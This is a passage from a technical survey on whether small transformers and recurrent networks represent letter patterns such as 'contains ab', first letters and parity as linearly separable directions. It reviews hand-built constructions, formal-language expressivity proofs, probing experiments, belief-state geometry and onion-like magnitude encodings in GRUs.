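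With a three-letter alphabet, the averages in the first two rows and the averages of six ReLU units with suitably different weights determine how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. If each position has access to the previous letter, a wide feedforward layer may therefore make "ab" separable even in an untrained network with no unit designed for "ab".

The difference of means can fail to separate two classes even when one coordinate separates them perfectly. For example, each of the 243 five-letter strings can be represented by a vector of its three letter shares and the average of u. The difference of means is then (0.10, 0.10, −0.20, 0.22), which depends on the letter counts as well as on "ab". Along this direction, "abccc" scores −0.04 and "bbaaa" scores 0.10, although only "abccc" contains "ab".

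| Direction, on all 243 strings | AUC | Accuracy with the halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.89 | 72% |
| The average of u alone | 1 | 100% |

The 72% is slightly lower than the 74% (179 of 243 strings) that the best linear rule reaches from letter shares alone. The 77% mentioned earlier requires a nonlinear rule or separate features that record which letters occur. If the network wrote u slightly more than twice as strongly, the difference of means would rank every string with "ab" above every string without it. That method's success therefore depends on the feature's scale, even though that scale doesn't affect whether the classes are separable. Comparing only strings with the same letter counts also solves the problem, because the letter shares cancel and only the last coordinate remains.

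### First letters and subsequences

An attention head can make "begins with c" separable by favouring the first position. Suppose the first position has an attention score of s and the others have a score of 0, so that the first letter gets e^s times as much weight as any other. To separate "caaaa" from "acccc", the single "c" in the first string must outweigh the four in the second, which requires e^s > 4. For strings of length n, the requirement is e^s > n − 1, so a head with a fixed s will fail once the strings are long enough.

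Chiang and Cholak suggested that this explains why transformers that had learned from strings of length 10 to check whether a binary string begins with 1 were hardly better than chance on strings of length 1,000. Multiplying attention scores by log n, where n is the string length, fixed the problem. Their hand-built solution avoids it by having a feedforward unit mark "1 in first place" before the second attention layer, so the other positions contribute nothing.

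A subsequence, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, needs more than the previous letter. In a left-to-right model, a first layer with uniform attention can give each position the share of "a" among the letters so far. A feedforward unit then computes

ReLU([share of a so far] + [current letter is b] − 1),

which is positive only at a "b" that follows an "a". In "cacbc", the "b" is in fourth place and the share of "a" there is 1/4, so averaging over five positions gives 0.05. In "cbcac", the only "b" comes before the "a" and the result is 0. The pattern is separable, but the gap can be as small as 1/n², because the signal passes through two averages.

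### Exact counts and parity

A linear classifier on letter shares can't pick out the strings with exactly one "a", just as a threshold on a count can't pick out those with exactly three "c"s. The vector for "acccc" is (0.2, 0, 0.8), halfway between the vectors for "ccccc" and "aaccc". Its score along any direction is therefore halfway between theirs, so no threshold can put "acccc" on one side and both of the others on the other side.

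Adding one nonlinear feature, ReLU(k − 1), where k is the number of "a"s, makes "exactly one a" linearly separable. The combination k − 2·ReLU(k − 1) is 1 when k = 1 and at most 0 for every other count, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out k = 1. Parity isn't linearly separable from k alone for the same reason, but it needs more ReLU features.

| Number of "a"s (k) | k − 2·ReLU(k − 1) | k − 2·ReLU(k − 1) + 2·ReLU(k − 2) − 2·ReLU(k − 3) + 2·ReLU(k − 4) |
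|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | 1 |

The last column is above 0.5 when the number of "a"s, k, is odd and below 0.5 when k is even. For strings of length n, a function of k with this pattern has to cross the threshold n times. Each straight piece of the function can cross it only once, so the function needs at least n − 1 bends. A single layer of ReLU units whose only input is k therefore needs at least four units for strings of length 5 and at least 99 for strings of length 100. A single feature that already alternates with k, such as cos(πk), would be enough.

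Chiang and Cholak constructed a two-layer transformer that recognises parity at any length with only nine dimensions. For strings of zeros and ones, uniform attention first computes the share of ones. At each position i, three ReLUs with weights 1, −2 and 1 then produce a narrow peak that is nonzero only if the number of ones, k, equals i. Spreading these comparisons over the positions avoids the many units they would otherwise require. In the second layer, one attention head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

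Parity is thus linearly separable at the end of this network, but only by a tiny gap. For strings of odd length, the final score is ±2·tanh(s)/n², where s sets how strongly the heads weight their favored positions and n is the length plus one for a marker token. With s = 1, that is ±0.015 for nine symbols and ±0.00015 for 99. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction that also begins with a uniform average. It handles strings without ones separately, using 1/(2n) minus the share of ones, which is the "contains a" rule with its sign reversed.

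### Separability depends on the features

Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *From Formal Language Theory to Statistical Learning*, proved that a pattern can be made linearly separable if it depends only on a finite list of yes-or-no features of strings, such as "contains ab", "has a before b", "begins with c" or "has at least two a's". With m features, there are 2^m possible combinations of answers. Each combination gets its own coordinate, which is 1 for strings with that combination and 0 for the rest. A linear rule can then separate the pattern by giving weight 1 to the combinations that fit it and 0 to the others, with the threshold at 1/2. Every string has a score at least 1/2 from the threshold, however long it is, because these coordinates don't shrink with length as averages do.

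The original features are often enough without the combinations. For example, "exactly one a" is linearly separable using the features "at least one a" and "at least two a's", by subtracting the second from the first. In Hayashi and Kamigaito's experiments, logistic regression on the original features classified artificial strings perfectly when the labels had no errors. However, "contains ab or ba but not both" isn't linearly separable using only the features "contains ab" and "contains ba", because it is their exclusive or (XOR), the standard example of a pattern that no single line can separate.

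The theorem is also limited because m features can distinguish at most 2^m groups of strings. Hayashi and Kamigaito showed that any fixed list of features fails to capture some simple pattern, such as whether the length is divisible by a large enough number. For example, features of the form "at least k a's", with k no larger than some t, can't capture whether the number of a's is even, because strings with t and t + 1 a's have the same features but different parity.

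Separability means very little if researchers can choose the features freely. Kontorovich (2007), in *A Universal Kernel for Learning Regular Languages*, notes that giving every pattern its own coordinate trivially makes all of them separable. He proved that a single mapping can make all regular languages separable even if each string has only finitely many nonzero coordinates. Regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, include all the patterns discussed here. A direction for "contains ab" is therefore interesting only because a transformer computed the features that make it possible.

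### The last layer and more informative tests

A network that classifies every string correctly through a linear output layer must have made the classes linearly separable at its last layer. Sälzer and colleagues, and Chiang and Cholak, study transformers with such an output layer. The classes must be separable whether the pattern is parity or "contains a", and even if the network has only memorised the strings. A probe that finds a perfect direction at the last layer therefore only confirms that the network is accurate. The difference of means may still fail to separate the classes there, as the "ab" example shows.

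Earlier layers are more informative. In the hand-built network for "ab", the first attention layer copies the previous letter, the feedforward layer computes u, and the second attention layer averages u.

| Activations after | "ab" separable from the average over positions | "ab" separable at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Letter vectors | no | no |
| First attention layer | no | no |
| First feedforward layer | yes | no |
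| Second attention layer | yes | yes |

If a trained network used this method, probes should show the same sequence. A different sequence would suggest another method. For example, attention weights that depend on the letters are nonlinear, so a network could combine "a" and "b" without a feedforward unit. The impossibility results above don't rule this out, because they apply only to uniform averages. Probing only the last position would miss the step at which the pattern first becomes separable.

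Another test is to probe for patterns the network wasn't trained to detect. The hand-built network has no unit for "ba" and produces the same final vector for "cbaccc" and "cbcacc", though only the first contains "ba", so no probe on its last position can detect "ba". If a network trained only on "ab" has a direction for "ba", the direction must have come from training or chance, because the task doesn't require it. Testing on new strings is also useful, since correct answers on five-letter strings guarantee separability only for those strings.

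### Grammar symbols in low-dimensional subspaces

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu et al., 2026) extended this kind of construction to patterns made of other patterns. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace a symbol with a sequence of symbols. For example, the rules S → XY, X → ab or ba, and Y → cc or ca generate four strings, including "abcc". The construction covers grammars in which every string takes the same number of levels to generate (two in this example) and no symbol can contain itself.

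The network recovers the symbols from the bottom up. In each transformer block, attention heads gather the letters or symbols that belong to the same parent. A feedforward network then acts as a lookup table and writes a number for the parent on a new coordinate. After "ab", for example, it writes the number for X. A grammar with d levels needs d transformer blocks, followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers that work out which letters can come next. Each block needs one attention head for each shape the tree of rules can take, so the network can stay small even if the grammar generates exponentially many strings.

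Nandakumar and colleagues conclude that transformers can store grammar symbols in low-dimensional, linearly separable subspaces, but their proof suggests a narrower reading. In the transformer blocks, the symbols of one level share a single coordinate for each tree shape. If three symbols have the values 1, 2 and 3, no threshold on that coordinate separates the middle one from the other two, for the same reason that "exactly one a" fails. The later feedforward layers produce a separate neuron for each possible next symbol, with value 1 if the symbol is allowed and 0 if it isn't, so a single direction is enough to separate the two cases. These layers rely partly on peaks made from three ReLUs with weights 1, −2 and 1, as in the parity construction.

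The construction also uses a simplified network, whose attention depends only on position and omits the softmax, the exponential formula that normally sets the weights. It gives grammatical states their own neurons, whereas trained networks seem to represent more features in an activation than it has dimensions. The number of tree shapes would be very large for ordinary language. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave open how training could produce such a representation.

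### What training may do instead

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Chiang and Cholak tried to train transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their parity solution, and none learned the task under any settings they tried. Even a small change to the one weight in their solution that computes the share of ones ruined its accuracy. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers an explanation: flipping any bit changes parity, and transformers that fit such functions must lie in very steep minima of the loss. The minima for parity got steeper as strings got longer, while those for majority, which asks which of two symbols is more common, showed no significant change. Transformers easily learn majority, which a single direction can separate given the letter shares.

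Training can also stall at a simpler solution. Varre and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous three. The test loss stayed for long periods near the values expected from using no previous symbols, then one, then two. They proved that the gradient nearly vanishes at such partial solutions when the sequences are long and the weights are large. Their models predicted symbols rather than detecting substrings, but a network learning to detect "ab" might similarly spend a long time using only letter counts. A linear probe at that stage could reach 74% on five-letter strings without any information about order.

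## Experiments on small networks trained on artificial languages

Researchers train small networks on artificial languages to find out whether training produces directions for letter patterns. A language here is a set of strings, such as all strings that contain "ab".

### Automaton states in recurrent networks

Many of these experiments use the states of a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) as labels. A DFA is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. Three states are enough to check whether a string of the letters a, b and c contains "ab".

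| State | String so far | Next state after "a" | After "b" | After "c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no "ab", doesn't end in "a" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no "ab", ends in "a" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | contains "ab" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The machine accepts a string that leaves it in state 3. A probe for the state must distinguish state 1 from state 2 as well as detect "ab".

Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, compared linear and nonlinear probes of this kind on recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a single vector as its memory. They generated about 500 random regular expressions, which are formulas for regular languages, and trained a network on each. The smallest automaton for each language had up to 14 states. Each training set had 1,000 strings, half of them outside the language. The researchers made these by swapping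 or shuffling the letters of strings in the language, so letter counts alone gave almost no clue to whether a string belonged to it.

A nonlinear support vector machine and MLPs of various sizes did not predict the automaton's state significantly better than logistic regression or a linear support vector machine. No decoder recovered the full set of states well, and accuracy fell as the number of states grew. Even an oversized nonlinear decoder never fitted its training data perfectly. The network's vectors for some states probably overlapped, since the nonlinear decoders should have done better if the states had been separate but arranged in a complicated way.

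Merging a few states made decoding much more accurate. At each step, an algorithm merged the pair of states that raised accuracy most. Fewer classes always make decoding easier, so Michalenko and colleagues compared the algorithm with random merging, which needed more steps to reach 90% accuracy. In a network trained on simple email addresses, an early merger joined two states that both read runs of letters from a to d, but in different parts of the address.

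A network that merges two states of a minimal automaton must misclassify some strings. If it merged states 1 and 2 above, "cc" and "ca" would produce the same vector, and the network couldn't classify both "ccb" and "cab" correctly. Such errors add little to the training loss if they occur on few training strings. A linear probe may therefore fail to find a letter pattern because the network hasn't learned to track it.

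### Transformers without position information

In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) determined exactly which patterns one type of transformer can recognise. This type uses fixed-precision numbers and ordinary softmax attention, and each position attends only to earlier ones. It has no positional encodings, the vectors that normally tell a transformer where each token is.

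They proved that these transformers recognise exactly the languages that a simple logic can define. The logic has "and", "not", a test for the letter at a position, and a single operator for time, P ("past"). Pφ is true at a position when φ was true at some earlier position. A string belongs to the language if the formula is true just after the string's end. For example, P(a) defines the strings that contain a, and P(b and P(a)) defines those that contain an a with a b somewhere after it.

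The operator doesn't specify how far back the earlier position is, so no formula can define "an a directly before a b". Li and Cotterell give the equivalent condition that the smallest automaton for the language must never return to a state it has left. The automaton for "contains ab" breaks this rule, since "cac" takes it from state 1 to state 2 and back. With only the letters a and b, the automaton would never go back. Any string with an "a" somewhere before a "b" would then contain "ab", so the substring and the subsequence would be the same pattern. The definition used in the experiments therefore requires an alphabet of more than two letters.

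One half of the proof builds a transformer for any formula. Each part of the formula has its own coordinate, which is 1 at positions where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. So for every pattern the logic can define, some transformer has a direction that separates the positions where the pattern holds from the rest, and the gap between the two groups doesn't shrink as strings get longer.

The main obstacle is rounding. To check for an earlier "a", an attention head can average over all earlier "a"s. If there are too many of them, each weight is so small that it rounds to zero, and the head detects none of them. Li and Cotterell solve this with another layer. A feedforward unit marks every "a" at which the head still detected an earlier "a", which can happen only near the beginning of the sequence of "a"s. This limits the number of marks, so a later head can average over them without its weights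 rounding to zero. An earlier "a" exists if either head detects one.

The other half of the proof shows that the logic can describe everything such a transformer computes, which also limits what probes can detect. With fixed precision, an activation can take only finitely many values, and for each value some formula picks out the positions where it occurs. A probe sorts these values into two groups, so the logic could define any pattern the probe detects. Therefore no probe, linear or not, can detect "ab" in strings of every length from the activations of such a network, though one could still succeed on strings up to some fixed length.

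To test the theory, Li and Cotterell trained transformers with five layers of width 64 on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They ran each task 15 times, with five random seeds and three learning rates.

| Language | Strings in it | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT-1 | contain "a" | 100% | 88.8% |
| PT-2 | contain "a" and later "b", gaps allowed | 100% | 98.3% |
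| FIRST | begin with "b" | 100% | 99.4% |
| LAST | end with "b" | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| LT-2 | contain "ab" as a substring | 62.1% | 57.9% |
| PARITY | have an even number of "b"s | 52.1% | 50.6% |

The transformers reached 100% on all the languages that the logic can define and on no others. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 100% on both groups in its best run, so the training data were sufficient to learn the tasks.

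The mean for "contains a" is surprisingly low for such an easy pattern. One reason may be that every positive example had exactly one "a". That letter makes up 0.002 of a 500-letter string, but it made up at least 0.025 of each positive training string. A network that averaged the letters and learned a threshold suited to short strings would miss the "a" in long ones.

The pattern "ends with b" failed because the networks produced their output at a separate end marker, where a network without position information couldn't determine which letter came last. At the last letter itself, the pattern would be separable before any layer had run, because the token embedding identifies the letter.

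Most transformers also let each position attend to itself. Without positional encodings, this makes the network weaker. An average of identical vectors is the same vector, so the activation after "b" is identical to the activation after "bb" in every layer, and no probe could distinguish the two. For the language of strings that begin with "bb", the best accuracy was 95.8% when positions could attend to themselves and 100% when they could not.

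Li and Cotterell's results for "ab" don't apply to transformers with positional encodings. They proved that adding an encoding has the same effect as adding statements about positions to the logic. If one of these statements is "position m is directly before position n", the logic can define "contains ab". This is consistent with the hand-built network for "ab", which needs an attention head that selects the previous position. But Li and Cotterell didn't train networks with encodings or determine which statements the common encodings correspond to.

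### Directions for "contains a", subsequences and parity

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three languages, then probed the transformers for the automaton's state. The definitions are easier to follow with some of the letters renamed.

| Language | Form of its strings | Best next-symbol accuracy | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDP-1 | letters other than a and x, then "a", then letters other than y | 100% | separable |
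| LDP-2 | letters other than a and x, then "a", then letters other than b and y, then "b", then letters other than z | 100% | separable |
| RDP-1 | letters other than x, then "a", then letters other than a and y | 98.3% | intermixed |

In LDP-1, the state of a valid string depends only on whether an "a" has occurred. In LDP-2, the final state means that an "a" has occurred, followed at some point by a "b". These probes therefore found directions for "contains a" and for the subsequence "ab" in networks that had never received labels for either.

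RDP-1 looks similar, but its strings divide at the last "a" instead of the first. In a string without an "x", the state depends on whether an "a" or a "y" came more recently, which a transformer without position information can't always determine. A nonlinear probe also fell short of perfect accuracy, and the network itself made mistakes, which suggests that the information is missing rather than stored nonlinearly.

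Li and Cotterell joined the outputs of all attention and feedforward sublayers into one long vector and mapped it linearly to a plane, where a linear classifier separated the states. With five layers of width 64, the joined vector would have 640 numbers. A direction in the space of these vectors can combine coordinates from several layers, so the result doesn't show that any single layer has a direction for the pattern. The evidence covers only three languages.

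Parity can be decoded linearly from a single layer of a trained transformer, despite the 52.1% above. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe on layer 3 of a transformer trained on parity was 99.93% accurate, and an MLP probe was 99.95% accurate. Li and Cotterell's test strings were much longer than their training strings, and their networks had no positional encodings, which may account for much of the difference.

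*Refit the Probe* also tested whether the network used the probe's direction. Removing it lowered performance by about 32%, more than removing any of 200 other directions matched for the size of the change, which had almost no effect. The activations still contained information about parity after the removal, so the direction affected the network's behaviour but wasn't the only place that held this information.

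### Networks that predict the next symbol

A next-symbol predictor receives no labels for patterns, so any direction for a pattern in its activations is a by-product of prediction. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a very small predictor with one layer, one attention head and width 64. They trained it on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three letters. Such a model moves at random between its hidden states and emits a letter at each step.

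A linear probe was fitted to map the activation to a list of the most recent letters, with a separate coordinate for each letter at each distance back. The best linear rule for predicting the next letter from such a list was then applied to the probe's output. The predictions were poor before the attention layer, but after it they were about as accurate as predictions from the true list. The network's output weights also nearly matched the probe and the rule combined, especially for lists of about six letters or more. The network therefore seems to have had directions for patterns like "the letter two places back is b".

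Even a perfect list of which letter is in each position doesn't make "contains ab" linearly separable. The strings "abcc" and "ccab" contain "ab", while "acac" and "cbcb" don't. In every position, the first pair has the same two letters as the second pair. For example, each pair has one "a" and one "c" in first place. Any weighted sum over letters and positions therefore gives the two pairs the same total score, so no threshold can have both strings with "ab" above it and both strings without "ab" below it.

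"Ends in ab" is easier to detect than "contains ab", because a linear rule can add the coordinates for "a" in second-to-last place and "b" in last place and require both. The network needs a nonlinear step to detect "contains ab". Dai and colleagues proved that a single layer of ReLU units can convert the list of coordinates into a longer vector with one coordinate for every possible sequence of recent letters. A linear rule can then detect "ab" by adding the coordinates of all the sequences that contain it. However, for a three-letter alphabet and a window of eight letters, this requires 6,561 coordinates.

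In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used a much larger network with the architecture of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 12 attention heads and width 768). They trained it on context-free grammars with seven levels, in which each hidden symbol becomes two or three symbols of the next level and the last level consists of letters. Strings could be up to 729 letters long. In one grammar, the hidden symbol 9 becomes "121", "33" or "11", so a probe for 9 is close to a probe for a short substring. But the symbol 8 can become "331", which also contains "33", so the network needs some context to determine which symbol is present.

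The table shows how accurately linear probes on the last layer recovered the hidden symbols of the hardest grammar, which had three letters and three symbols on most levels.

| Letters the symbol covers | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with fixed averaging | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| 4–9 | 97.6% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| 8–27 | 94.3% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
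| 16–81 | 88.4% | 93.2% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| 32–243 | 85.9% | 93.5% | 77.5% | 68.6% |

Training made a large difference at every level. The version with fixed averaging replaced learned attention with uniform averages over windows of various lengths, and the hidden symbols were at least as easy to decode from it as from ordinary GPT-2. Uniform averages with feedforward layers between them can therefore capture much of the hidden structure, as the hand-built networks suggest.

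Rather than using an ordinary single direction, each probe combined the activations at all positions of the string, with weights that depended only on position. For a string of 300 letters, each prediction was a linear function of 230,400 numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a probe limited to one position, with or without its immediate neighbours. This was enough to recover a hidden symbol almost exactly at the last letter the symbol covers. The information was therefore linearly readable close to where a left-to-right network first has access to all the letters involved.

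### When the directions appear in training

In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) followed hidden symbols through training. The networks were similar to GPT-2, with either 6 layers of width 512 or 12 layers of width 256, and had to predict only the last letter of each string. The grammar had eight symbols at each level and expanded three times, with each symbol becoming two or three symbols of the next level. The test strings used only rules that produce three symbols, so each string had 27 letters.

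The test loss fell in steps, and Parley calculated the height of the early plateaus. At the first, the network used only the two letters before the missing one. It couldn't distinguish whether the last three letters came from a single three-part rule or from a two-part rule with an unrelated letter in front. The calculated loss is ln 2 + ¾ ln 2, or 1.21, equivalent to an even choice among 3.4 letters. At the next plateau, the network could recognise the three-part rule, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, equivalent to an even choice between two letters.

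Parley trained separate linear probes for each layer at four points in training. Between the first two plateaus, the hidden symbol behind letters 22 to 24 became decodable. The network needs this symbol to identify the last three letters as a unit. The symbol behind letters 19 to 21 became decodable at the next stage, and the one behind letters 1 to 9 at the final stage. In both 6-layer and 12-layer networks, this last symbol was decodable only from about the middle layer onwards.

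A probe's result can therefore depend heavily on when training stopped and which layer the researcher chose. Varre and colleagues saw similar plateaus. If a small network has no direction for a pattern, more training or more layers may produce one. Parley's three-layer networks didn't reach the final plateau on strings that mixed two-part and three-part rules, even when the networks were wider and trained for about ten million steps.

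### Beliefs about a hidden state

Predicting each next symbol well can require a network to store information that matters only for later symbols. Suppose a process repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. After "01", the next symbol must be the random bit, because only the fixed 0 and 1 can produce this pair. After "10", it is equally likely that the 0 was the random bit and the next symbol is 0, or that the 1 was the random bit and the next symbol is 1. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the longer continuations differ. A good predictor therefore has to store the difference between two strings that have the same letters in a different order.

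Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers store such differences linearly. For every string, they calculated the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T(x) is the matrix of probabilities of emitting letter x and moving from one state to another, the belief after x is

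η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear regression from the activations to the belief states. For a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three letters, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern in a triangle. Regression on the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer reproduced the pattern with a mean squared error of 0.0004, a typical error of about 0.02 on probabilities that range from 0 to 1. The result also held when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the regression mapped every activation to the middle of the triangle.

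Another process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. No single layer represented these states well, but the combined activations of all layers did. Distances between belief states in the combined activations matched the true distances (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented information beyond the next symbol, spread across its layers.

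Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and the trained networks developed theirs through training. Because Shai and colleagues didn't edit the activations, their experiments don't show whether the networks used these representations.

### How close the labels are to the training task

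With artificial languages, researchers can label every string with its correct state, hidden symbol or belief, and they can change the data one feature at a time. But many of these labels are closely tied to what the network learned to output.

In LDP-1, "x" can appear only after the first "a", and "y" only before it. A network that assigns the right odds to "x" and "y" must therefore separate the states before and after the first "a" at its last layer, by the same log-odds argument that applies to a network trained to answer "yes" or "no". Li and Cotterell's probe included the last layer, so it was almost certain to succeed once the network predicted accurately. Mess3 is similar because its next-symbol odds largely preserve the distances between belief states.

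Allen-Zhu and Li's comparison with DeBERTa also shows that the training task matters. DeBERTa is trained to fill in missing letters using the letters on both sides. It was slightly ahead of ordinary GPT-2 on symbols that cover 4 to 27 letters, but behind on longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that about 20 surrounding letters are usually enough to fill in a gap, so training does little to make the network store anything longer.

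RRXOR is a harder test because its belief states contain much more information than is needed to predict the next symbol, and no single layer represented them linearly. This result comes from only one process and one network design, but it is a reason not to assume that a letter pattern will have a direction in a given layer if the network's output doesn't depend on the pattern.

The small alphabets also make linear separation easier. Most of these networks had two or three letters and at least 64 dimensions, which is more than enough for every letter and many combinations. A network that has to store 676 two-letter substrings in 64 dimensions might use a different arrangement.

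### An experiment on "contains ab"

No published study appears to have trained a small character-level transformer to detect a substring and then compared a linear probe with the difference of means. Li and Cotterell came closest when they trained networks without positional encodings on "contains ab", but they reported only the accuracy of those networks and probed ones trained on other languages. The other experiments also found their directions with trained probes.

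A suitable experiment could use a two-layer transformer of width 64 with positional encodings and all 6,561 strings of length eight over a, b and c. Of these strings, 3,977 (61%) contain "ab". There are far too many strings for perfect separation in 64 dimensions to happen by chance. One copy of the network would learn to classify strings by whether they contain "ab". For comparison, another would learn a task that depends only on letter counts, and a third would stay untrained.

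After each sublayer, the researchers would fit a logistic probe, an MLP probe and two versions of the difference of means. One version would compare all strings that contain "ab" with all strings that don't. The other would make this comparison only among strings with the same letter counts, then average the differences. Of the 45 possible combinations of letter counts, 28 include strings both with and without "ab".

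*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each layer and position of small GPT-2-like networks, whereas *Refit the Probe* shared one probe across positions. Separate probes would show where "ab" first becomes separable, and a shared probe would test whether its direction is the same at every position. For a stricter test, the researchers could train the probes on strings with "ab" in the first half and test them on strings with it in the second half.

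The researchers could then edit the activations along each direction to test whether the network uses it. They should also repeat the experiment with 26 letters and fewer dimensions, which would leave the network less room for separate directions. None of this would take much computing time, since each of Li and Cotterell's experiments took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

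## Small networks that store information without a separating direction

A network with few dimensions may store every letter of a string in a form that no linear probe can read. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found such a form in small recurrent networks that repeat strings (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024).

### Repeating a string from memory

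The networks were GRUs (gated recurrent units), whose memory is a single vector h. For each symbol, a GRU computes a vector u of new content and a vector z of gates between 0 and 1, then updates every coordinate of its memory:

new h = (1 − z)·(old h) + z·u.

A coordinate whose gate is 0 keeps its old value, and one whose gate is 1 takes the new value.

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of widths from 48 to 1,024 to repeat strings of up to nine symbols, chosen at random from a set of 30. After the string and a start marker, the GRU had to output the same symbols in order, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input. Since a GRU can't access earlier positions, its memory at the end of the input had to hold the whole string. After training on a million strings, the narrowest repeated 95% of new strings without a mistake, and those of width 128 or more repeated practically all of them.

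Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace, so that some coordinates hold the first symbol, others the second, and so on, possibly after a rotation of the whole space. They tested it by combining two strings. Suppose the target is "bdac". The GRU reads "xdyc", which has the right letters in second and fourth place, and "bqar", which has them in first and third. The experimenters then take its memory of "xdyc", overwrite the coordinates for the first and third positions with those from "bqar", and let the GRU continue. If the hypothesis is right, it should output "bdac". They learned the rotation and the assignment of coordinates to positions by gradient descent, keeping the GRU fixed.

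The next hypothesis was that the GRU has subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Such a GRU would store "bdac" as "bd", "da" and "ac", so changing one letter in the middle would mean replacing two pairs. The edit works as before, but it changes only one letter at a time because changing several could overwrite most of the memory.

Neither hypothesis explained the narrowest GRUs, so Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates. In the GRU of width 1,024, the gates of different coordinates closed sharply at different positions, and each coordinate then kept the value it held. In the GRU of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so later symbols were stored in the same coordinates at smaller and smaller scales. This suggested that the size of a symbol's contribution encodes its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because a decoder has to remove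 the outer layer before it can read the next.

To test this, they learned a vector E for each symbol and a scale s for each position j. Replacing the symbol at position j then means adding a scaled difference to the memory:

h′ = h + s_j·(E[new] − E[old]), where s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

The numbers g, γ, β and b are also learned, with a separate value for each coordinate. The term γ^j lets the scale shrink by a constant factor from one position to the next.

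| Width | Edit: one subspace per symbol | Edit: one subspace per pair | Edit: magnitude | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

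An edit counted as successful only if the GRU then produced the entire target string, and the probes had to recover all the symbols at once.

The magnitude edit also works on the wide GRUs, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate a wide GRU's gates closely enough to work, because those gates also close in order and each coordinate has its own rate of decay. The evidence for onions in the narrow GRUs is that the magnitude edit works there while the subspace edits and ordinary probes fail. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential decay, the edit's accuracy fell to 21%.

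At width 256, a linear probe recovered 89% of strings, but editing single-symbol subspaces worked only 18% of the time. Storing symbols in pairs could explain the difference. If the memory holds "da" and "ac", a probe can read the "a" from either pair, but an edit that changes it in only one leaves the memory inconsistent.

If each pair at each position had its own direction, adding up the directions for the substring "ab" would make "contains ab" linearly separable. The edits show only that each pair has a subspace, and the network might still store the two symbols separately within it.

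### Several letters on one axis

An onion representation can encode a string as a single number. For example, "a" can be +1 and "b" −1, with each letter weighted 0.4 times as much as the one before it. Three letters then have weights 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so "aba" becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76.

| String | Value | Second letter is "a" | Contains "ab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 1.56 | yes | no |
| aab | 1.24 | yes | yes |
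| aba | 0.76 | no | yes |
| abb | 0.44 | no | yes |
| baa | −0.44 | yes | no |
| bab | −0.76 | yes | yes |
| bba | −1.24 | no | no |
| bbb | −1.56 | no | no |

Every string has a different value, so no information is lost. The value 0.76 is positive, so its first letter is "a". Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, which is negative, so the second letter is "b". Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is "a". This works for any length if the scale factor is below 0.5, because the later letters then contribute less in total than the current one. Csordás and colleagues built a small model that works this way, with a fixed factor of 0.4 and learned vectors for the symbols, and it repeated strings perfectly in all five training runs.

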